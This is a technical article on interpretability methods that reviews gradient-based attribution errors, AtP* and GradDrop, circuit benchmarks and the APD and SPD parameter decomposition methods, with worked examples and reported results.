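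The AtP\* paper identifies two causes of missed nodes, and its method addresses both. One cause is saturated attention, which mostly affects queries and keys. AtP\* recomputes the softmax with the replacement query or key, then multiplies the resulting change in the attention shares by the gradient with respect to those shares. In the two-position example, the first share falls by 0.50 and the gradient with respect to it is 1, so the estimate is 0.50, which is correct. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. The correction doesn't help with self-repair because it still changes one query or key at a time.

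The other cause is cancellation. A node can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and these effects can have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, it becomes −0.99 and the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

AtP\* disrupts the cancellation with GradDrop, which blocks the gradient through one layer at a time. It calculates an estimate with each layer blocked and averages the absolute values, with a small adjustment because blocking the node's own layer always gives zero. Suppose the network in the example has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives 1.00, and blocking any of the other ten layers besides the node's own gives 0.01, so the adjusted average is 1.10/11 = 0.10. This matches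 the true total only by coincidence, but the node is no longer near the bottom of the list.

There is less evidence for cancellation than for saturation. Kramár and colleagues examined the three neurons whose ranking GradDrop improved most. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, as expected if a large indirect effect was cancelling it. The third had no direct effect, so something else must have hidden its total effect, perhaps cancellation between two indirect routes.

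Both corrections can still miss nodes, so Kramár and colleagues also provide a statistical test. They set aside the highest-scoring nodes, replace random subsets of the rest, and compare the average effect of subsets that contain a given node with that of subsets that don't. The test uses these comparisons to calculate an upper limit on the effect of any missed node, at a chosen confidence level such as 99%. It assumes that the effects of nodes roughly add up, which isn't true of redundant nodes.

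The AtP\* paper measured the gains on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters by counting the forward passes needed to find and confirm the nodes with the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching needed fewer passes than every alternative tested, including searches that replace nodes in groups. AtP\* improved on it, and for attention nodes in the largest model, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax. GradDrop needs an extra backward pass for every layer, which wastes compute when there is no cancellation to fix. It also helped less when averaging over many prompts, because cancellation on one prompt often disappears on another.

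### How gradient scores compare with other methods

Syed and colleagues recovered hand-found circuits well by keeping the connections with the highest gradient scores. They mainly compared this method with ACDC, a slower search that replaces the activations on one connection at a time and discards the connections that barely matter. The gradient method did better on two of the three tasks and ACDC on one, even though ACDC needs many forward passes and the gradient method needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. On the task of identifying the recipient of an object, only six connections outside the known circuit had scores with an absolute value above 0.25.

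Running ACDC on the connections that survived the gradient screening gave better results than the gradient scores alone on a Python documentation completion task.

Circuits found by hand may be incomplete, so later benchmarks test whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, keep between 0.1% and 100% of a model's connections and replace the activations on the rest with those from a contrasting prompt. One of their measures is the average gap between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's over all these sizes, where 0 is best. These are the results for the cases where they could run every type of method:

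| Method | Recipient task, GPT-2 | Recipient task, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Gradient scores | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

Gradient scores did much better than random ones, and in Qwen-2.5 they also beat the exact patching measurements they approximate. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did worse because it was slow, so they ran it on fewer examples. They add that it measures each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many at once. Integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points, did best overall on the benchmark.

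Gradient scores do less well when the sign of the score matters. The benchmark's other measure scores circuits on how well they perform the task, so a method has to separate helpful connections from harmful ones. Edin and colleagues report averages of 0.27 for random scores, 0.93 for gradient scores, 1.56 for integrated gradients and 2.13 for their own method, GIM, where higher is better. On the recipient task in Qwen-2.5, plain gradients scored 0.26, slightly below random. APD squares its estimates before ranking components, so the measure that ignores signs better indicates how it would perform. On that measure, GIM loses most of its advantage and performs about as well as integrated gradients.

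A method can also select circuits well but estimate individual effects badly. GIM flattens the softmax during backpropagation, halves the gradient at products and holds the scaling in normalisation layers constant. Zhang and Wang compared its scores for single heads and neurons with the exact effects, and found it less accurate than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 cases. This is unsurprising, since Edin and colleagues designed GIM to estimate what happens when several interacting parts change together. For choosing active components, the joint effect is arguably the better target, because the strict definition covers removals in every combination.

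Zhang and Wang also compared plain gradient estimates with the true effects for the five parts with the largest true effects in each of 14 combinations of model and task. They expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Task | Combinations | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the recipient of an object | 5 | 15% to 22% |
| Choosing a larger number | 4 | 7% to 44% |
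| Recalling facts | 5 | 42% to 69% |

The error depended more on the task than on the size of the model. Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters had an error of 20% on the recipient task and 53% on factual recall, similar to the errors of smaller models.

Large errors didn't always ruin the ranking. On factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, the average error was 52%, yet the rank correlation with the exact effects was 0.72, the highest Zhang and Wang report. In Pythia-410M, the correlation was only 0.35. In GPT-2, keeping the 20 highest-scoring heads on the recipient task recovered 95% of the right ones, but a top-20 cut-off can still drop an important head. One head that responds to repeated names ranked 7th by true effect, but the gradient underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th.

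Rezaei Jafari and colleagues proposed relevance patching, which replaces the gradients with coefficients from a different set of backpropagation rules. It raised the correlation between estimated and exact effects from 0.006 to 0.956 for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, but the gains for attention outputs were smaller. Its rule for attention treats the attention shares as constants, so no credit flows back to queries and keys. This avoids the errors of the softmax gradient, but a component that holds only query or key weights would get no credit through its own head, however large its effect.

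*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects were particularly effective in a competition based on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. APD can't easily filter components this way. The benchmark is for finding which parts of a model are used for a task, so researchers can compare a part's effects across many prompts, but APD has to choose the active components separately for every input.

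### From activations to weights

Braun and colleagues expected the softmax problem but didn't measure it for parameter components, because none of the networks they used to test APD contains attention. We therefore don't know how often the problem would have changed which components APD selects in a transformer.

The basic error should carry over, because removing a component from a key matrix changes the keys, and those changes pass through the same softmax as a replacement key would. Cancellation carries over too, as in the earlier GELU example. It may be a bigger problem for APD, which scores single inputs and so can't remove it by averaging over inputs.

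The remedies carry over less well to parameter components. AtP\* can correct all the queries together because each query affects only how its own token distributes attention, and it uses a similar shortcut for keys. A component in a query or key matrix changes the vectors at every position at once, so each component would need its own attention calculation. GradDrop would multiply APD's already large number of backward passes by the number of layers. Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to decompose a four-layer language model into subcomponents, and those in the attention layers typically span several heads. Using GradDrop with APD's attributions on that model would take about 200,000 backward passes for each token position.

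The test for missed nodes transfers more easily, since one can remove random subsets of rejected components just as one replaces random subsets of activations. But Kramár and colleagues use their estimates only to decide which nodes to check first, then measure the true effect of each promising node, so a node that scores too high adds one forward pass. In APD, a component that scores too high replaces another, and training proceeds as if the choice were correct.

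## How well did the method work in experiments?

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew, so they could compare its components with the expected ones. These networks had at most two ReLU layers and no attention, so they avoided the worst errors of the gradient scores. APD found roughly the expected components in most of them, often after a lot of tuning. Its successor, SPD, came closer to the expected answers. SPD's developers attribute part of the improvement to dropping the gradient scores, but neither group tested that claim directly.

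### Superposition models

The first tests used the toy model of superposition in two sizes, one with 5 features and 2 hidden dimensions and one with 40 features and 10 hidden dimensions. The expected decomposition has one component per feature, containing that feature's column of $W$. Standard factorisations such as singular value decomposition can't produce this many components, because they split a matrix into at most as many parts as its rank, which here is 2 or 10.

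For each feature, Braun and colleagues picked the component whose column for that feature had the highest cosine similarity with the target's column. They averaged this similarity over the features, and did the same for the length of the component's column divided by the length of the target's. Both averages are 1 for a perfect decomposition. APD's average cosine similarity was 0.998 in the small model and 0.996 in the larger one, and its average length ratios were 0.893 and 0.935.

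The directions are therefore almost exactly right, but the columns are 7% to 11% too short. Since the components sum to $W$, the missing parts must be in other components.

A single component containing all of $W$ would also score a perfect 1 on these two measures, because both are computed one column at a time, regardless of what else the component contains. A plot of APD's components for the five-feature model is better evidence that it separated the mechanisms, since each component in the plot has one large column.

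### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

The compressed computation network has to output $x_i+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for 100 features with only 50 neurons. When one feature is 1 and the rest are 0, the matching output is about 1.6 instead of 2. APD is meant to explain what the network does, including its errors, so its components should reproduce the 1.6.

Braun and colleagues measured each neuron's contribution to each function by multiplying how strongly the neuron reads the feature by how strongly it writes to the corresponding output. For every feature, APD learned a component that used the same neurons as the target network, though the neurons' contributions were again somewhat too small. They attributed much of this shrinkage to surplus slots in batch top-k, which caused some functions to be split between components.

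The researchers also ran an ablation test in which they removed a random half of the components on each input. In one set of runs they always kept the components belonging to the active features, and in the other they always removed them. Keeping these components left the output almost unchanged in most runs, while removing them increased the error a lot.

The exceptions came from components that had partly learned a second function. If such a component was removed on an input that needed its second function, the error was high even though the feature's main component was kept. The errors therefore fell into two clusters.

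This is stronger evidence than a low error on the sparse forward pass because it tests many combinations of removals, as the strict definition of "inactive" requires, but it covers only a sample of them. The removals were random, so they would rarely include the worst combination, and components were always removed completely, never partially.

The test also provides little evidence about the gradient scores. Braun and colleagues decided which components to spare by matching them to the features, which they already knew, rather than by using the scores. The result supports the components that APD ended up with, but it would look the same if the scores had been wrong about the size of every effect.

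### Two layers, and a network written by hand

A second version of the network splits the 50 neurons between two layers, so that the neurons for one function can be in both. APD again found components for the individual functions, and these components used neurons in both layers. This matters because methods that decompose one layer at a time would have to piece such a mechanism together afterwards. The half-removal test gave results similar to those for the one-layer version, but more components carried two functions than in that version, and some functions were still spread over several components.

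The correct decomposition of these networks is an inference about what training produced, whereas Braun and colleagues wrote the hand-coded network's weights themselves. That network takes a number between 0 and 5 and four on-off control inputs. Each control input switches on its own function, a sum of a sine and a cosine with random coefficients, and the network outputs the sum of whichever functions are on. Ten neurons, typically spread over two layers, approximate each function with straight-line segments. Each neuron helps approximate only one function, so the correct decomposition sorts the weights into four groups.

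APD did this only approximately. Most of the weights in each component belonged to one function, but some components had nonzero weights where the target has none. Two components were also missing their output weights in one of the layers, and those weights appeared in other components instead. Braun and colleagues say that they cherry-picked this run and that small changes to the settings produced widely different results. They suspect that hand-written weights are harder to decompose than trained ones, and that the simplicity term may penalise a component too heavily for having a few isolated weights in a layer.

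The sparse forward pass nevertheless matched the four functions almost perfectly. So a decomposition can reproduce the outputs very well while putting some weights in the wrong components, which the weak definition of "inactive" allows.

### SPD on the same networks

SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents and learns their causal importances instead of calculating gradient scores. Bushnaq and colleagues ran it on all the trained networks used to test APD and added some harder ones. In two of the harder networks, they inserted an identity matrix between the step that compresses the features and the step that expands them again.

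| Superposition model | Direction match, APD | Direction match, SPD | Size ratio, APD | Size ratio, SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 features | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 1.010 |
| 5 features, identity added | none given | 1.000 | none given | 0.992 |
| 40 features, identity added | none given | 1.000 | none given | 1.031 |

SPD removed nearly all of the shrinkage. Its direction match is also stronger evidence than APD's, because SPD could not have got a perfect score by combining features in one subcomponent. Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix, whose columns are all parallel, so it can't match two columns that point in different directions.

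The identity matrix doesn't change the network's output, but it tests an argument for parameter decomposition. Sparse dictionary methods can keep dividing a single linear map into ever finer pieces, each for a narrower set of inputs. Braun and colleagues had argued that parameter components can't do this because they must add up to the original weights. SPD's results were consistent with that argument. The method had 20 subcomponents available for the five-feature model but used only two for the identity matrix, the fewest that can sum to a matrix of rank two.

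Bushnaq and colleagues say that APD did not learn the right mechanisms in these models, but they give no scores or settings for the attempts, so we can only guess why it failed.

The gradient scores could have contributed. One example is the pentagon network with a bias of −0.35 and the identity matrix added as one more component. When the first feature is 1, removing either the first column or the identity matrix reduces the output from 0.65 to 0, so their true effects are equal. But the network uses $W$ twice and the identity matrix once, so the first column scores 0.894 and the identity matrix 0.447. If k is slightly too low, batch top-k tends to drop the identity matrix first, although the network needs it whenever any feature is on.

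APD also struggled on networks with more than two layers, which Bushnaq and colleagues attribute to its sensitivity to settings. SPD decomposed a three-layer version of the compressed computation network, with 51 neurons and 102 features. Adding a layer made APD's sensitivity worse, although Braun and colleagues had found larger toy models easier to tune and hoped that the sensitivity would fade with scale. It may still fade in wider networks.

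SPD's results on the two- and three-layer networks depended on the random seed. In the two-layer network, the neurons' contributions were consistently a little too large, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't know why. SPD also does less than APD during training. APD has to assemble a mechanism that spans two layers while it trains, whereas SPD finds the rank-one pieces and leaves the grouping until later. Bushnaq and colleagues could group the pieces easily because they knew which ones belonged together.

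### The dispute over the output matrix

APD split the compressed computation network's output matrix into about 100 parts, one per feature, while SPD found what looks like a single mechanism of rank 50. Both methods split the input matrix, which carries the features to the neurons, into about one part per feature.

Bushnaq and colleagues weren't sure which answer to expect. They blame APD's choice of k, and they also prefer SPD's answer because it reproduces the network's computations more cleanly, none of its masks activate a second function by mistake, and the neuron contributions are closer to the target's. They say it also fits a theory of computation in superposition that was unpublished at the time.

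A counting argument also favours SPD. Suppose two features use the same neuron, whose outgoing weight is 1. If two components each handle one feature, each needs the full weight of 1. Their weights then sum to 2, but faithfulness requires them to sum to 1. If they split the weight equally, each produces only half of its feature's output.

The same limit applies to 100 features on 50 neurons. Suppose the output matrix has rank 50 and is the sum of 100 rank-one pieces, each writing in the direction of its own feature's output. On average, each piece can supply only half of that output by itself. If APD's components produce the whole output, something else has to cancel the surplus, such as extra directions within the components or a spare component that top-k never keeps, whereas a single rank-50 mechanism has no surplus.

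SPD does not give this answer at every setting, however. When Bushnaq and colleagues set the penalty on causal importance too high, SPD also broke the output matrix into roughly one subcomponent per feature, but the importances of the relevant subcomponents fell far below 1 and the reconstruction error was high. When they set the penalty too low, several subcomponents of the input matrix were active for the same feature. A researcher can check for these problems without knowing the right answer, which makes the penalty easier to set than k.

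Double counting across layers may have contributed to APD's answer, along with a badly chosen k. A component that holds both the input and output weights for a feature is counted twice, so it scores about 2 if removing it would lower an output by 1. In SPD's solution, the feature's input weights and the shared output matrix are separate components, and each scores only 1, although removing either would also lower the output by 1. Top-k selection therefore favours joint components like those APD found. No experiment has separated this bias from the effect of k.

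### What the compressed computation network computes

The network later proved to be a less suitable test than it had seemed. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025) asked whether the network really computes 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. Networks that do something like this are said to compute in superposition, and they are interesting because they can't be interpreted neuron by neuron. Braun and colleagues had chosen the name "compressed computation" because they already suspected this case was different.

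The trained network seems to do better than should be possible with 50 neurons. A network that computed half of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest would have an average squared error of 0.083 per active feature, since the error on an ignored function averages 1/6. The trained network's error is about 0.06.

The network's skip connection explains this. The network represents each feature as a random direction in a 1,000-dimensional space, and the dot product of two such directions usually has a magnitude of around 0.03. As a result, the skip connection, which should pass each feature straight through to its own output, also leaks a little of it into all the others. The neurons have to correct for this leakage as well as compute the ReLUs, as if the task were $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+Mx$, where the matrix $M$ mixes the features.

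Bhagat and colleagues found that the network's advantage grew with the size of $M$ and disappeared when they removed $M$. When they moved a trained network to the task without mixing and continued training, its error immediately rose to 0.083 or more. The directions the neurons use lay mainly in a 50-dimensional space determined by $M$. They also built a network from $M$ alone, without training. Its errors followed a similar pattern, but it did not match all the trained network's properties.

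This finding weakens the claim that the right answer was known, though APD's components still use the same neurons as the target network for each feature. Part of what those neurons compute is a linear correction that involves all the features together, and nobody has fully worked out how the network computes it. Success on this network also isn't evidence that APD can separate functions computed in superposition, because the network probably contains none.

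In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) created a replacement by removing the skip connection and training the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. Training on squared error still led to the simple solution, in which the network handles half the features and ignores the rest. The fourth power gives large errors more weight, so ignoring a feature raises the loss sharply, and the network learned all 100 features about equally well. Its loss was about 28 times lower than the simple solution's.

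The experiments also showed most of how the network does this. Each feature switches on its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. The output matrix approximately inverts the input matrix, turning each pattern of active neurons back into the right feature. In a test of whether the sets identify the features, placing one feature's activations on another feature's neurons made the network respond most strongly with the second feature's output in every case.

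This provides a much better ground truth for checking parameter decompositions, including for the output matrix on which APD and SPD differ. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to try both methods on it but have not reported any results.

### Four explanations for APD's fragility

Bushnaq and colleagues offer four hypotheses for why SPD is easier to train than APD. Since SPD makes all its changes at once, comparing the two methods can't show how much each change matters.

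Bushnaq and colleagues describe APD's results as very sensitive to k. In Braun and colleagues' tests, though, the weights on the loss terms mattered more than k. With k unchanged, limiting components to rank one per layer almost stopped functions from splitting or merging.

That last result is the closest thing to a controlled experiment in either paper. It points to a difference covered only indirectly in the four explanations, which is that SPD's subcomponents have rank one from the start. Some of SPD's advantage may come from this restriction, which APD could have adopted while keeping both top-k and the gradient scores.

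Gradients from the output error reach only the components that top-k selects, so a component wrongly rejected on an input is not trained by the error on that input. The selection can also change abruptly as scores change, which tends to make training unstable. SPD removes a random amount of each unimportant subcomponent, so almost all of them remain partly present and continue to receive gradients.

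APD's components often died, which fits this explanation. For the one-layer compressed computation network, APD had 30 spare components, while SPD started with exactly 100 subcomponents and found all 100 in the input matrix. The comparison is less favourable to SPD for the deeper networks, where it started with 400 subcomponents for two layers and 500 for three.

APD can easily lower its simplicity penalty by shrinking a component. In the earlier copying example, the kept component ended at 0.9 and a rejected one had the missing 0.1, so the faithfulness term didn't penalize the shrinkage. SPD has no such penalty on the size of its weights, and its size ratios are close to 1.

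The numbers in the table support this explanation better than any of the others. But Braun and colleagues attributed the same shrinkage to interference between features in the superposition models, and to surplus places in batch top-k in the compressed computation network. SPD's training differs from APD's in ways that could also affect both of these causes.

If the attribution scores are wrong, APD trains the wrong components. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that consistent errors in the scores push training in a consistently wrong direction, which could be disastrous when only a small region of weight space contains the right answer. This is plausible, and the double counting of weights in different layers is such an error. But their evidence comes from other research on attribution methods, not from APD's own scores.

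Bushnaq and colleagues mention that attribution methods sometimes fail basic sanity checks, citing Adebayo and colleagues' *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). That paper tested methods for highlighting the pixels that matter to an image classifier. One check replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, which should change the highlighted pixels. Plain gradients passed this check. The methods that clearly failed were guided backpropagation and the related Guided Grad-CAM, which alter the gradient as it passes back through the network. The studies of attribution patching are better evidence against APD's scores because they compare plain gradient estimates with actual interventions.

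### The missing direct test

Neither the APD paper nor the SPD paper plots gradient scores against measured ablation effects, which would be the most direct check of the scores. The only evidence comes from experiments run for other purposes.

APD's sparse forward pass, which used the components that the gradient scores selected, closely reproduced the compressed computation network's output. The scores must therefore have been good enough to pick a workable set. But training had adjusted those components for thousands of steps to work whenever the scores selected them, so biased scores could have produced an equally good match.

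Only one reported experiment changed how the scores were calculated. For the smallest superposition model, Braun and colleagues switched to gradients from the network formed by the components. They needed this change to get their results, so the source of the gradients mattered there. But both versions use the same first-order formula, so comparing them doesn't measure how much the approximation harms the results.

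A better experiment would replace each gradient score with the component's exact ablation effect and leave the rest of APD unchanged. If training then became stable on the identity-matrix model or the three-layer network, inaccurate attributions would be the likely cause of the instability, whereas the other explanations would become more plausible if training remained as fragile. On networks this small, computing the exact effects would take little or no more compute than the gradient scores.

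## Can a better attribution formula repair the errors?

Using exact ablation effects is one way to improve APD's scores. Braun and colleagues suggested integrated gradients for cases where saturation makes the gradient vanish. Second derivatives and Shapley values, both used in pruning research, are two other options.

These formulas differ in which of the strict definition's dial settings they use. The settings form a cube with one dimension per component, and gradient attribution uses only the slopes at the corner where every dial is at 1.

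### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, developed integrated gradients to find which parts of an input, such as the pixels of an image, account for a network's output. One of their examples is the function $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient attributes none of the rise to $x$. Integrated gradients average the slope along a path from a baseline, here $x=0$, to the actual input, which includes the part where the function rises. The scores add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline, a property called completeness.

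The method also works on weights. *Restoring without Forgetting* (2026) derives a version for image restoration networks, which follows a straight line between two sets of weights and approximates the integral by sampling points on the line. For APD, the main question is which path to follow.

One option is to integrate the gradient along a separate path for each component, turning its dial from 1 to 0 while the others stay at 1. The integral equals the exact ablation effect, but running the network once without the component gives the same result. Sundararajan and colleagues use between 20 and 300 gradient calls to approximate the integral. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrating separately for each attention head, with only ten points per path, would take about 25 GPU-days per task on a model with 8 billion parameters.

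The other option is to scale all the components together:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{c,o}(x)=\int_0^1 \nabla_\theta f_o(x,\alpha\theta^*)\cdot P_c\;d\alpha$$

This path is the diagonal of the cube, from all dials at 0 to all dials at 1. The gradients along it don't depend on $c$, so the same gradients can be used for every component.

In the sigmoid example, components A and B each add 4. The shared path takes the sigmoid's input from 0 to 8 and its output from 0.5 to 0.9997. The two components split this rise equally, so each scores 0.25, up from 0.0013. Five evenly spaced points along the path are enough to get this number. Both components now outrank component C, whether C adds 0.01 or 0.1 to the output. Exact ablation effects, which gradient attribution is meant to approximate, gave the wrong order when C added 0.1, so the shared path does better than they do on this example.

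The shared path also corrects the double counting across layers. When we scale both weights by $\alpha$, the neuron with weights 2 and 3 outputs $6\alpha^2$, whose average slope is 6, the true effect. In the pentagon network, if the bias stays at −0.35 while $W$ grows from zero, component 1 scores 0.291 when the first input is 1 and 0.067 when it is 0.5. Both scores match the true effects, so batch top-k could compare these two inputs fairly.

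Attention improves less. In the two-position example, with the query held fixed, the key component's score rises from 0.00045 to 0.069. That is still seven times too small, but it outranks the component that adds 0.001, so top-k with k = 2 would keep the right pair.

Integrating the gradient along the path does not fix the errors at ReLU gates. With contributions of 3 and −5, the neuron's input is $-2\alpha$, which is negative all along the path, so the gate never opens and both components still score 0. With contributions of 3 and −2, the gate is open all along the path, so the scores are still 3 and 2, which ranks the components in the wrong order.

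The same thing happens in any ReLU network without biases that applies $L$ matrices in sequence. Scaling all the weights by $\alpha$ leaves every gate unchanged and multiplies every gradient by $\alpha^{L-1}$. The integral of $\alpha^{L-1}$ from 0 to 1 is $1/L$, so each component's integrated score is its gradient score divided by $L$, and top-k would select the same components.

The calculation needs a full set of gradients at each point on the path. With 20 points, the one-layer compressed computation network takes 2,000 backward passes per input, compared with 130 forward passes to remove its components one at a time. The intermediate networks may also behave strangely. For example, halving every weight in a chain of four matrices cuts the signal to a sixteenth, and the network wasn't trained to work at that strength.

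### Second derivatives

Optimal Brain Damage, which LeCun, Denker and Solla published in 1989, scores each weight by half the loss's second derivative times the weight squared. APD could similarly add the second-order term to its estimate, making the predicted change in output $o$

$$-\delta_{c,o}+\tfrac12 P_c^\top H_o P_c$$

A Hessian–vector product gives $H_oP_c$ without building the enormous matrix $H_o$. According to Zhang and Wang, this takes about three times as much computation as a backward pass.

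The correction works well for small changes on a smooth curve. If a component adds 1 to a sigmoid whose total input is 2, removing it lowers the output by 0.150, compared with a first-order estimate of 0.105 and a second-order estimate of 0.145. In the GELU example, where a component supplies the entire input of −1, the correction gives the estimate the right sign, but its size is 0.038, only a quarter of the true change.

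A second-order correction helps much less for a saturated sigmoid, because the second derivative there is about as small as the first. The scores of A and B rise from 0.0013 to 0.0040, but their true effects are 0.018, and C still outranks them when it adds only 0.01. At the sigmoid's steepest point, the second derivative is zero, so the score stays at 1.0 for a true effect of 0.48. The scores of components that feed a single ReLU don't change either, because its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold.

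Components that span several layers can get worse. Suppose one component produces the whole output $f$ by passing the signal through $L$ matrices in a row, without biases. Turning its dial to $\gamma$ gives an output of $\gamma^L f$, so the second-order estimate of the drop is

$$Lf-\frac{L(L-1)}{2}f$$

For two layers this is $f$, which is exact. For three layers it is 0, so a component that produces the entire output would look inactive. For four layers it is $-2f$, which has the wrong sign and twice the correct magnitude.

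Zhang and Wang tested second-order corrections on attention heads, replacing activations instead of removing components. They also tried splitting the change into several steps and correcting each step. The table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, on the same scale as before.

| Model and task | Plain gradient | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
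|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, finding the recipient | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, finding the recipient | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too expensive |
| Gemma-2-2B, recalling facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, finding the recipient | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error because the change in activation was so large that the second-order term overshot. APD's components can also be large changes.

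On factual recall, the five-step correction and integrated gradients agree with each other almost perfectly but miss the measured effects by 41%. This is odd, because both should approach the exact effect as the steps get smaller. Perhaps the model's response is too jagged for ten points to capture, or the gradients and the interventions didn't measure quite the same thing.

A bigger problem is that the correction takes more compute than the measurement it approximates. Each head needs its own Hessian–vector product, which takes one forward and two backward passes, while patching the head takes one forward pass and is exact. Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only the heads whose second-order term is large relative to the first-order estimate, but computing that ratio already requires the Hessian–vector product.

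### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. To apply them to parameter components, we start with none and add them one at a time in a random order. A component's Shapley value is the average change in the output from adding it, over all possible orders. Because the component is added to many different partial networks, the average includes corners all over the cube. The table gives the exact Shapley values and the other scores for the earlier examples, ignoring signs.

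| Example | Exact ablation | Gradient | Second-order | Integrated, shared path | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 4 and 4 | 0.018, 0.018 | 0.0013, 0.0013 | 0.0040, 0.0040 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Closed ReLU, 3 and −5 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Open ReLU, 3 and −2 | 1, 2 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 2, 1 |
| One component in two layers | 6 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Apart from exact ablation, only Shapley values detect the suppressing component in the closed ReLU. In half of the orders, it is added after the component that contributes 3, and the output falls from 3 to 0. But the other component gets the same score, although the strict definition counts it as inactive.

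The number of orders grows so fast that nobody can calculate exact Shapley values for a real network. *MODEL SHAPLEY* (Chu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) estimates them for language model parameters with a second-order approximation that needs only one backpropagation.

A second-order approximation makes the problem manageable because it contains only individual terms and interactions between pairs. Averaged over all orders, each pair's interaction splits equally between its two members, so there is no need to go through the orders. For components that sum to $\theta^*$, the Shapley value for removal is

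$$-\delta_{c,o}+\tfrac12P_c^\top H_o\,\theta^*$$

The product $H_o\theta^*$ is the same for every component, so it only needs to be calculated once per output. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) uses closed forms like this to credit training examples for the progress a model makes in each training step. Chu and colleagues reduce the computation further by using Fisher information to approximate the loss's second derivatives with products of gradients, one block of parameters at a time.

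Chu and colleagues report that their scores make fine-tuning and compression more effective. Both uses require a parameter's importance over a whole dataset. The method averages its estimates over mini-batches, so it doesn't provide the separate score for each input that APD needs.

One could apply the formula above to the outputs on a single input, but it would have the same weaknesses as any Taylor expansion at the full weights. In the sigmoid example, it gives A and B 0.0067 each, although their exact Shapley values are 0.25. With the closed ReLU, it gives both components 0.

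### Direct ablation and shortlists

Removing components one at a time and running the network after each removal avoids all of these approximations. The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has about 10,000 subcomponents in use, so this would take about 10,000 forward passes per text if each pass removed one subcomponent at every token position. Measuring the effects at each of 512 positions separately would take 5.1 million passes.

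The results would be exact for single removals but wouldn't cover combinations. Testing every pair of subcomponents would take about 50 million forward passes, even without testing each position separately, and would still miss cases where three subcomponents can substitute for one another.

One way to reduce computation is to shortlist components using gradients and then check the shortlist by ablation, as Kramár and colleagues do with activations. They need the gradient of only the loss, but APD's formula needs a backward pass for every output. In this language model, making the shortlist would therefore take longer than the exact measurements it was meant to avoid. Random probes would make the shortlist worthwhile, since 200 probes and a shortlist of 1,000 would take 1,200 passes in total instead of 10,000.

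The right shortlist length depends heavily on the task. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, estimated the effects of all 14,336 neurons in an MLP layer of Gemma-2-9B, then replaced the largest estimates with exact measurements until the total error fell to 1% of the total effect. This took 32 measurements per layer for subject-verb agreement, 2,416 for finding the recipient of an object, and 5,664 for recalling facts.

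Zhang and colleagues also improved the estimates for neurons they didn't measure. They measured a small sample of neurons with both large and small estimates, and added the sample's median error to every unmeasured neuron's estimate. This helps because the errors of many neurons have the same sign on a given prompt. With 256 measurements per layer, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they used the same running time to measure only the neurons with the largest estimates. However, both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the correction improved the accuracy of the estimates more than the selection of neurons.

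Learning each attention head's typical error from earlier prompts gave larger gains. It cut the error in the heads' average effects by 75% to 79% on factual recall, but raised it by 52% on the recipient task in one model. Such corrections would be hard to use in APD, because it scores single inputs and its components change at every training step.

No shortlist based on gradients would include the component that contributes −5 to the closed ReLU, because its score is 0. A random sample of 32 from the 10,000 subcomponents would include any particular one only 0.3% of the time.

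### Errors that any single score will make

A better formula can remove the double counting across layers and much of the error from smooth saturation. Exact ablation also correctly measures the effect of removing a single component when that effect passes through ReLU gates. But no formula can avoid the errors that come from giving each component one number and ranking the numbers.

Redundancy causes some errors that no formula can repair if it gives identical components the same score. In the sigmoid example with C adding 0.1, the best single component to keep is A or B. The best pair is C with either A or B, which gives 1.08 against a target of 1.10, while A and B together give only 1.00. Since A and B are interchangeable, they get the same score, and C ranks either above both or below both. If C ranks above them, top-k picks the wrong single component, and if C ranks below them, it picks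 the wrong pair.

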